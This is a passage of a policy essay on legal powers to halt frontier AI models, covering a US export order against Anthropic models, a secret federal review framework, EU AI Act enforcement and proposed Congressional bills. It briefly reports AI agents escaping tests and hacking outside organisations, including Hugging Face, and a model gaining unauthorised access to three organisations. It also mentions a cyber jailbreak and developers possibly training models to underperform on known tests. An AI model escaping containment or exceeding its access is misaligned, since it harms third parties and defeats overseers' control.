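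Anthropic might also have used an exception for software that is already widely available. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this option plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's main argument that customers never received Fable 5, because Anthropic would also be claiming to have distributed the model widely.

The letter therefore had a strong legal basis for restricting people who handle the weights, but a weak one for restricting people who use the model remotely. If a court had limited it to the weights, nearly all customers would have kept their access, and it would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. This kind of control is also the closest that export law comes to affecting training. If the department barred foreigners from the weights of an unfinished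 model, it could slow a developer that employs many of them, but their American colleagues could complete the training run.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. The San Jose company builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked a judge to strike down the order and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime.

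Legion argues that Lutnick exceeded his authority under the 2018 act and other statutes. It had good reason to argue this, because Congress exempted decisions under the act from the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions as arbitrary. A challenger therefore usually has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue there is nothing left to decide. Legion can answer that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them, which is sometimes enough to prevent dismissal. If the judge dismisses the case, the department's reading of the law will remain untested, and officials will be able to use it again against a company that would rather negotiate than wait for a ruling.

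### The six questions for the June order

Lutnick had a stronger legal basis than Truman did in 1952, when Truman seized the steel mills without a statute authorizing it. Congress wrote the 2018 act with dangerous new technologies in mind, and the act clearly lets the department move quickly against a single company. But the act governs exports, and Lutnick used it in a way that removed a product from the American market.

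Criminal attacks on computers are a real danger to third parties, who have not chosen the risk. It is much less certain that this jailbreak increased the danger, because Anthropic's tests suggest that attackers could have got the same help from other models.

Developers had no shared way to measure how serious a jailbreak was, and nobody had tried to reach a private agreement on one before the order. Anthropic started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others only afterwards. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. If the partners had agreed on such a scale before June, Anthropic and the department could have argued about a jailbreak's score.

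If Sacks is right, the administration first tried one milder measure, asking Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also mentions a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence, and a company cannot easily fix a flaw without proper evidence of it. Lutnick could have limited the letter to the countries named in the regulation, or given Anthropic a few days to start checking nationality. He could also have let trusted institutions use Mythos 5 from the start, as he did under the second letter. The broader order also disrupted security work, because the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them.

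The order did badly on reasons and appeal. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but nobody had told it the criteria for getting one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of through rules that apply to everyone.

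The letter also had no end date or condition for ending it, and was to stay in force until the bureau sent another. The House members asked what criteria would lead the department to lift the requirement and who would decide. In practice, this was decided in daily negotiations, and the resulting terms allow Lutnick to impose the requirement again.

Some people suspected the government was acting on a grudge, since the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hegseth greeted the order by writing that "every passing day proves" the department had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities. But two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

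### The case for speed and secrecy

A jailbreak can spread online within hours, while an export rule can take months to write and a lawsuit can take years. If Fable 5 had been providing cyber weapons, a government that waited for public comments would have failed in its duty. The letter took effect the same evening, and officials reversed it quickly, whereas the funding pause on virus research lasted more than three years. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, defended the department's record by pointing to how much it had done in two weeks.

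There are sound reasons for secrecy too. A public letter that described the flaw would have told attackers where to look. It also makes sense that Trump classified the hacking tests under Executive Order 14409. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn what the NSA considers possible. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

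These arguments justify only part of what the government did. The need for speed can justify acting before a hearing, but not going without one afterwards. Secrecy did not require withholding the technique from Anthropic's engineers, who had to know it to block it. Attackers also gain nothing from learning which official decides, how long the decision may take or what a company must do to get its model back online. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* proposes a similar division between secret and public information for the review of new models. Officials would keep the tests classified but publish a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether the review applied to them.

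### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had shown officials what the models could do and, at their request, first released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI had waited those 12 days although no law required it to and it had received no letter.

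In early August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with companies that also included Meta and Nvidia, and those present agreed to it. The White House decided not to publish the framework, although Trump had classified only the tests and the threshold. An official told Axios that the government does not have to broadcast everything unclassified.

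People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Several officials take part, and no single office is in charge. Open models, which nobody can withdraw after release, are exempt.

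Developers who were not in the discussions could not tell whether the rules applied to them, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy. The White House had still not released the framework in October, so Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, was asking which models it covered and whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

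### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only because, although no single step created a licensing system, a company that has watched the government shut down Anthropic's models will treat the next request as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, had reached the same conclusion by 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

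The best evidence for this argument is Kessler's answer to Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, who asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Because its administrators mention this penalty for staying out, the voluntary programme is at least partly compulsory.

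The arrangement still differs from a real licence. Releasing a model without the review breaks no law. The penalty depends on a reading of export law that a court might reject, and it works best against a hosted model with many foreign customers. A developer that could verify nationality might keep serving Americans throughout. The large companies may also like the arrangement. Just Security argues in its essay on the executive order that leading developers gain from helping to write the rules and choose the trusted partners, because newcomers then have to get past both the government and their competitors.

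The licensing argument is nevertheless right about how the system works for the biggest American developers of closed models. It is also right that the system has a serious weakness, because an informal licence lacks the protections of a formal one. A company refused a licence under a statute can usually demand reasons and appeal, while one that agrees to wait has no decision to challenge. The Center for American Progress concedes that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could use the same secret process to favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested.

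Even a strict version of this system would do little to slow development. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally for months before the government's 30 days begin.

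## How EU law provides for a failed industry code

The US Commerce Department had to stretch an export law to take two Claude models offline, but the European Union already had a law on AI models. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the existing law that most directly addresses what a government may do when developers fail to agree on a standard. The Act gave companies and other interested groups until August 2025 to produce a code of practice, and let officials write common rules if those groups failed to do so. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on AI models through its AI Office.

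### What the Act requires of developers

The rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those with capabilities advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

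Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it (partly by trying to defeat its safeguards), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The article doesn't specify any tests or a level of capability at which the developer must stop. Legislators left those details to the code.

### The code and the fallback

The deadline for the code was 2 May 2025. Paragraph 9 of *Article 56* allowed the Commission to set "common rules" for carrying out the duties if nobody could finalise a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. A committee of national officials could have voted those rules down. The Commission could also have done nothing, which would have left developers with the duties but no agreed way to show that they were meeting them.

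If talks on an industry code fail, the EU's remedy under Article 56 is a standard written by officials. Halting a model requires grounds other than the failed talks.

The AI Office started drafting the code in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, and 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the working groups. They published three drafts and missed the May deadline. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed it on 1 August, one day before the fallback deadline.

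The code contains twelve commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*). A company that signs the safety chapter promises to define in advance which systemic risks it will accept, and to go on developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria, so the code creates a common procedure without a common safety standard. OpenAI and Anthropic could both follow it and stop at different points.

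By early August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer had signed.

Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company outside the code faces more complex compliance work and may come under closer scrutiny. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. A developer that would rather race than pause therefore still has duties under the Act if it rejects the code, whereas in the United States it could stay out of a voluntary agreement and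 have no such duties.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the digital omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. Its preamble also states that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, so signing one does not prove that a company obeys the law.

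The omnibus left the fallback in Article 56(9) unchanged, but it is unclear whether the Commission can still use it, because the code was finished in July 2025, before the August deadline. The Commission must keep evaluating whether the code achieves its objectives, and it might decide that the code is inadequate for the agents of 2026. It could argue that the deadline applies only to finishing a code, so it may find the code inadequate at any time. A developer could reply that legislators meant the fallback only for the start of the system. The Commission has the better argument, because a fallback limited to the start would be of little use if the code failed later.

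### How the Commission can halt a model

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $13 billion, about what OpenAI earned in 2025, the maximum would be $390 million. A developer that expected to gain much more than that by keeping a model on sale might choose to pay the fine rather than comply.

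The Commission can request new safeguards against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and recall requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission would need more evidence to demand a better filter than to take the model off the market. A court would probably avoid that result by applying the proportionality tests.

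The AI Office can usually take several steps before a halt. It can ask for documents and then test the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the office to demand the weights and at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. The office can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests measures. If the provider offers safeguards in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lutnick reached a similar agreement with Anthropic in June, but no statute set out a procedure for it.

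According to the Act's preamble (reproduced by Springlex), providers have the procedural rights that EU product law gives to manufacturers. The Commission must give the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. If the danger is too urgent for that, it can act first but must hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Before imposing a fine, it must send preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for written observations and give the provider access to its file. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can see most of the file without redactions. EU courts can suspend or annul a measure, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

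Under the procedural rules, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggests an infringement. This emergency power is the EU's nearest equivalent to the is-informed letter, and developers have grounds to challenge it. The Commission wrote the rules under two articles of the Act that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings that may lead to a fine. A developer could argue that a power to halt a model is more than a detail. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the new rule only settles the timing. The rule also sets no maximum length for an emergency halt, although the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires similar measures to run for a specified period.

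### What the Commission has done so far

Developers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The digital omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not change the timetable for models.

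The July breach at Hugging Face came less than two weeks before enforcement began. The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Reuters (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

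*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the office has been asking developers whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

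As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer or restricted a model under these powers. Its unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With so few people covering every large developer in the world, the office will have to rely heavily on the companies' own tests.

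### Why the Act may not cover a model before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model from the Act before the developer places the model on the market. The digital omnibus did not change this exclusion. The exclusion is a problem for the Commission's investigation because the agents escaped during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers think it puts testing outside the Act's scope.

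Suppose a company trains a model in a French data centre with 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for systemic risk. Its tests show that the model can take over corporate networks without help. The company never sells the model, but its staff use it to write code for the next one.

The Commission could not stop a company from training a model it never intends to supply. Article 2(8) excludes that training from the AI Act, and the duties for models fall on companies that place them on the EU market, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The company might still have to tell the Commission about the model, because Article 52 requires notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and a company usually knows this before training ends. But the company could reply that this duty also falls on providers, and that it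 is not a provider because it never intends to supply the model.

Internal use is less clear. According to the Act's preamble, the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that the duties do apply to some internal use. The Commission could argue that writing the next model's code is essential to supplying that model. The company could answer that Article 2(8) excludes exactly this kind of development, and that a preamble cannot override an article. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out four readings under which the Act would cover internal models, which the Commission could draw on. The company's position is strongest while the model does only research, and would be much weaker if the company also used the model to answer customers' questions.

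If the model escaped during a test and broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue and the police could investigate, but the Commission would still have no clear power to make the company stop using the model. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

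If the company later decided to sell the model, the Commission would have more legal grounds to act. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, so the company would have to account for the escape. A company that had signed the code would also have promised to assess the model's risks during development. But breaking the code is not in itself an offence, and the company might have used the model internally for a year before deciding to sell it.

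The table shows the Commission's powers at each of the four points where a government can stop a model.

| Point | Can the Commission order a halt? | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | No | Article 2(8) excludes development before release |
| Internal use | Perhaps, if the use is essential to a product or affects people's rights | The preamble suggests this, but no article says it clearly |
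| Release | Yes, under Article 93 or as an emergency measure | Only for the EU market |
| Continued access | Yes, by withdrawal or recall | Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Article 2(8) still requires research and development to follow other EU law, including data protection law. That law applies whenever a company processes personal data, even for a model it has not released. An Italian regulator used it to stop an AI service before the AI Act existed.

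On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted and offered to lift the order if OpenAI made most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI published more information about its training data, let people object to the use of their data, and asked users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company called disproportionate.

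The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured one effect of the order by comparing the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, more people in Italy used tools that get around online blocks, which made the block easy to evade.

The Garante acted much as Lutnick did three years later. It began with an order, named one company and left that company to cut off all its local users. But it published its reasons at once and gave OpenAI a list of conditions within two weeks. These conditions made the halt a moratorium, and OpenAI knew how to end it.

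Data protection law is nevertheless a poor tool for halting a dangerous model. It protects people from misuse of their data, so a regulator would be stretching the law by using it to stop a model that was trained lawfully but can attack power stations. The order also did not stop OpenAI from developing new models in the United States.

### The EU design under the six questions

The Commission has better legal authority to halt a release than Truman had to seize the steel mills or Lutnick had to withdraw Fable 5, because an elected parliament and the member states' governments passed the Act with AI models in mind. Its authority to take emergency measures is less secure, and it has no authority to halt training.

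The Act requires more evidence as the burden on the developer grows. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations only triggers duties to test and report. To demand safeguards, the Commission needs evidence about the particular model, which it can gather through its own tests. A panel of independent experts can also examine the danger. It advises the AI Office and held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

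Private agreement succeeded to the extent that most leading Western developers signed the code. They knew officials could write the rules if they refused, but the objection that they therefore did not sign freely has limited force here. Legislators imposed the duties and did not need the companies' consent, and signing settled only how a company would show that it was meeting them. Meta refused to sign, and the Commission did not shut it out of the EU market. The objection would be much stronger if refusing to sign were itself a ground for a halt.

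Other critics think the companies had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers got special access to the people drafting the code. Independent experts, not the developers, wrote the text, but the complaint is right about the most important part, because each company still decides which risks are acceptable. The Commission could correct this by finding the code inadequate and setting common limits under Article 56(9), if that power survives. Both objections may be partly true, since companies can feel pressure to sign and still win favourable terms.

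The Act provides several milder measures, such as requests for documents, binding commitments and extra safeguards. The Commission does not have to try them in order, since even the structured dialogue is optional, but a court could ask why it skipped a measure that would have worked.

The EU rules on reasons and appeals protect developers better than those applied in any of the American cases. Under them, Anthropic would have received written grounds in June and a hearing before the order or soon after it. These protections are still untested, and a court case could outlast a model's commercial life. An appeal does not automatically suspend a measure, so a developer would have to persuade a judge to let the model stay on the market during the appeal.

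The Act is weakest on how a halt would end. Article 93 sets no time limit for a restriction and no test for letting a model return. The Commission could fill this gap without a new law by giving the developer a list of the changes that would end the halt, as the Garante did in April 2023.

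## Bills that would let the US government stop frontier AI

EU officials can stop the release of a dangerous model but not its training. No US statute expressly gives officials either power. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills to change this, at least one of which would also let officials halt training. The bills would allow a halt because a model is dangerous or lacks official approval, not because developers failed to agree on a common safety standard. A statute that allowed a halt for that failure would resemble a 1933 law that the Supreme Court struck down.

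### The two bills of July

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced a bill that would make AI companies build a "kill switch". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, sponsored it. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the targets as systems that officials consider capable of "catastrophic harm". The department runs the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, but the officials who test frontier models work at CAISI, in the Commerce Department, so Homeland Security would probably need their help to judge a model.

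On the same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, they had cut it down from a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the bill's emergency power, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

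A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by giving help with a weapon that is not otherwise publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the earlier draft did not require the harm to come from one incident. The July version does, so it would not cover a model that helped criminals do $1 billion of damage through thousands of small thefts.

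The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day.

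Lutnick would have found it hard to justify his June order against Anthropic under these rules. If weaker models could find the same software flaws, the help Fable 5 gave was arguably available elsewhere. The July breach fits the definition better because the agents escaped control. But they caused minimal damage, so the secretary would have had to show that they might soon cause at least $1 billion in damage.

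The July bill would also require federal officials to use its emergency power if they want to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop a secretary from avoiding the hearing by sending an export letter on those grounds. But the secretary could still send one for a different stated reason, such as keeping technology from China.

A bigger problem is that the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, the emergency power would therefore miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

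Critics objected more to the limits on state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the bill would block new state rules immediately, while the private organisations meant to check developers' safety work would take years to set up. It also objected that developers would still decide whether to release models that posed a serious threat. That is largely true outside an emergency, since the July bill does not require official approval for releases. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

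### Bans, licences and limits on growth

A simpler bill, unveiled on 23 September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). To be effective, the ban would have to apply during training, before anyone knew for certain what the finished model could do. Officials would therefore need a proxy for superintelligence, such as computing power or test results, and their choice would determine how many ordinary models the ban also stopped.

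By early December, members of Congress had put forward three more detailed proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

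Schiff would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This would turn the informal reviews that followed the June order into a legal licensing requirement. Schiff and Trahan would rely on independent verification organisations to examine models. The SAFE AI draft would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release.

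The SAFE AI draft comes closest to the limits the developers have been discussing. CAISI could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could also limit training directly, since computing power is an input. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

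| Bill | What officials could stop | Trigger | Who decides | Appeal and duration | Status in early December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kill-switch bill | Continued access, and probably internal use | An emergency involving a system capable of "catastrophic harm" | Homeland Security | Unconfirmed | Introduced 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Training, internal use, release and continued access | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Hearing, then federal courts; 45 days, or 90 days and renewable | In committee |
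| FRONTIER Act, revised | Release, at least | A dangerous model | Commerce Department | Unconfirmed | Published, without Obernolte's formal backing |
| Superintelligence ban | Superintelligence, presumably from training onwards | A model that counts as superintelligence | Congress, with a new AI department to enforce the ban | Permanent; appeal unconfirmed | Unveiled 23 September |
| MONITOR Act | Release | No approval | Commerce Department | Until approval; appeal unconfirmed | Introduced 3 December |
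| SAFE AI Act | Release; training through limits on growth; other points perhaps through emergency orders | Failure to meet official standards, unacceptable danger, or a serious and immediate danger | Commerce secretary and CAISI | Sponsors promise due process; duration unconfirmed | Discussion draft, 2 December |

None of the bills was close to passing. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

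Some Republicans support a halting power. Maloy is a Republican, and *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee handling the July FRONTIER Act, backs a kill switch for models that "go rogue". But any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses when the new Congress begins. Democrats will then control Congress, but to enact a halting power they would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", although he signed the voluntary accord with developers later that month.

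### Amodei's June proposal

Before any of these bills appeared, Amodei proposed giving the government power to block AI models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before they may carry passengers. A qualified third party would have to test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Amodei did not propose a power over training, but wrote that stronger measures might become necessary if AI came to threaten humanity as a whole.

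Amodei wanted to limit the power to the four risks and to protect developers against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He did not specify the protections, but the July FRONTIER Act has several suitable ones, including written findings, a hearing in which the government bears the burden of proof, and a report to Congress on every order. These work well for a company that officials dislike, but they do much less to stop officials from leaving an ally's dangerous model alone, because then there is no order to challenge. Compulsory outside testing helps with that, provided Congress or the public sees the results.

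Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made the opposite complaint, arguing that the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought it could even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than under existing law. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was asking Congress for less than its chief executive had proposed in public.

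### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

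None of the three lets an official order a halt. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing or using a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A state can still ask a judge to order a halt under more general laws. Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. If Florida won, a single state's lawsuit would restrict training before Congress had decided whether training should be restricted.

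### The bills under the six questions

The federal bills would all give the government clear legal authority for a halt if they became law, but they differ mainly in the evidence they require. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government would have to show that a particular model is dangerous. Under Schiff's licensing system, a developer could not release a model without approval, so officials could stop one without proving anything. The Sanders ban would require no evidence about any particular model, because Congress would already have decided that the whole category was too dangerous.

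The bills rely little on agreement among developers. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers' safety frameworks to follow widely accepted industry practices, but it would not require the companies to agree on common limits. The secretary could restrict a model without suspending it, and would normally have to let the developer fix the problem first.

The July bill also has the best rules on appeals and on how a halt would end. Its main weakness is that the secretary could renew an order every 90 days for years. A judge could review each finding, but Congress would never have to vote on continuing the halt.

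### A model statute for a failed agreement

If Congress wanted to give developers one more chance to agree on a common safety standard, and to stop large training runs if they failed, a statute could read roughly as follows. The dates and figures are invented.

1. From 1 January 2028, nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations in the United States except under a common safety standard that the Commerce Department has approved.

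2. Any developer or group of developers may propose a standard. Within 90 days the department must approve it, amend it or reject it. It may approve only a standard that reduces the risk of the catastrophic harms listed in this statute and that outsiders can check.

3. If the department has approved no standard by 1 January 2028, it must write one. The halt ends when a standard takes effect, or after 12 months unless Congress votes to extend it.

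4. A developer may go ahead with a run if it shows that the run meets the requirements in clause 2. The department must hear its case within ten days, and the developer may appeal to a federal court.

A president enforcing this statute would have Congress's express approval, which Truman lacked. The limit applies to computing, not a model's output, so a court would probably use the less strict First Amendment test for rules about conduct. But a limit of 10²⁶ operations has the same gap as the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. Congress could set a lower limit, or let the department add a capability test if Congress specified which capabilities mattered.

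### Whether Congress has the power

Congress would rely on its constitutional power to regulate commerce between the states and with foreign countries, as the sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act do. A developer might object that a model it trains in Texas and never sells is not commerce. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), a case about people who grew marijuana at home for their own medical use. It held that Congress could ban this because home-grown marijuana as a whole could affect the national market.

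Regulating a large training run is much easier to justify. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The developer buys chips and electricity in national markets, and even a model used only by its own staff may help write products for sale. Congress could therefore regulate training and internal use directly, whereas the EU's AI Act generally applies only once a company puts a model on the market.

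The statute would be harder to defend in court if it also covered small experiments by hobbyists or academics. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity. Congress could reply that the limit on large runs would not work unless it also controlled small experiments. Under *Raich* it might well win, but it would have to show how the small experiments were connected to the limit on large runs.

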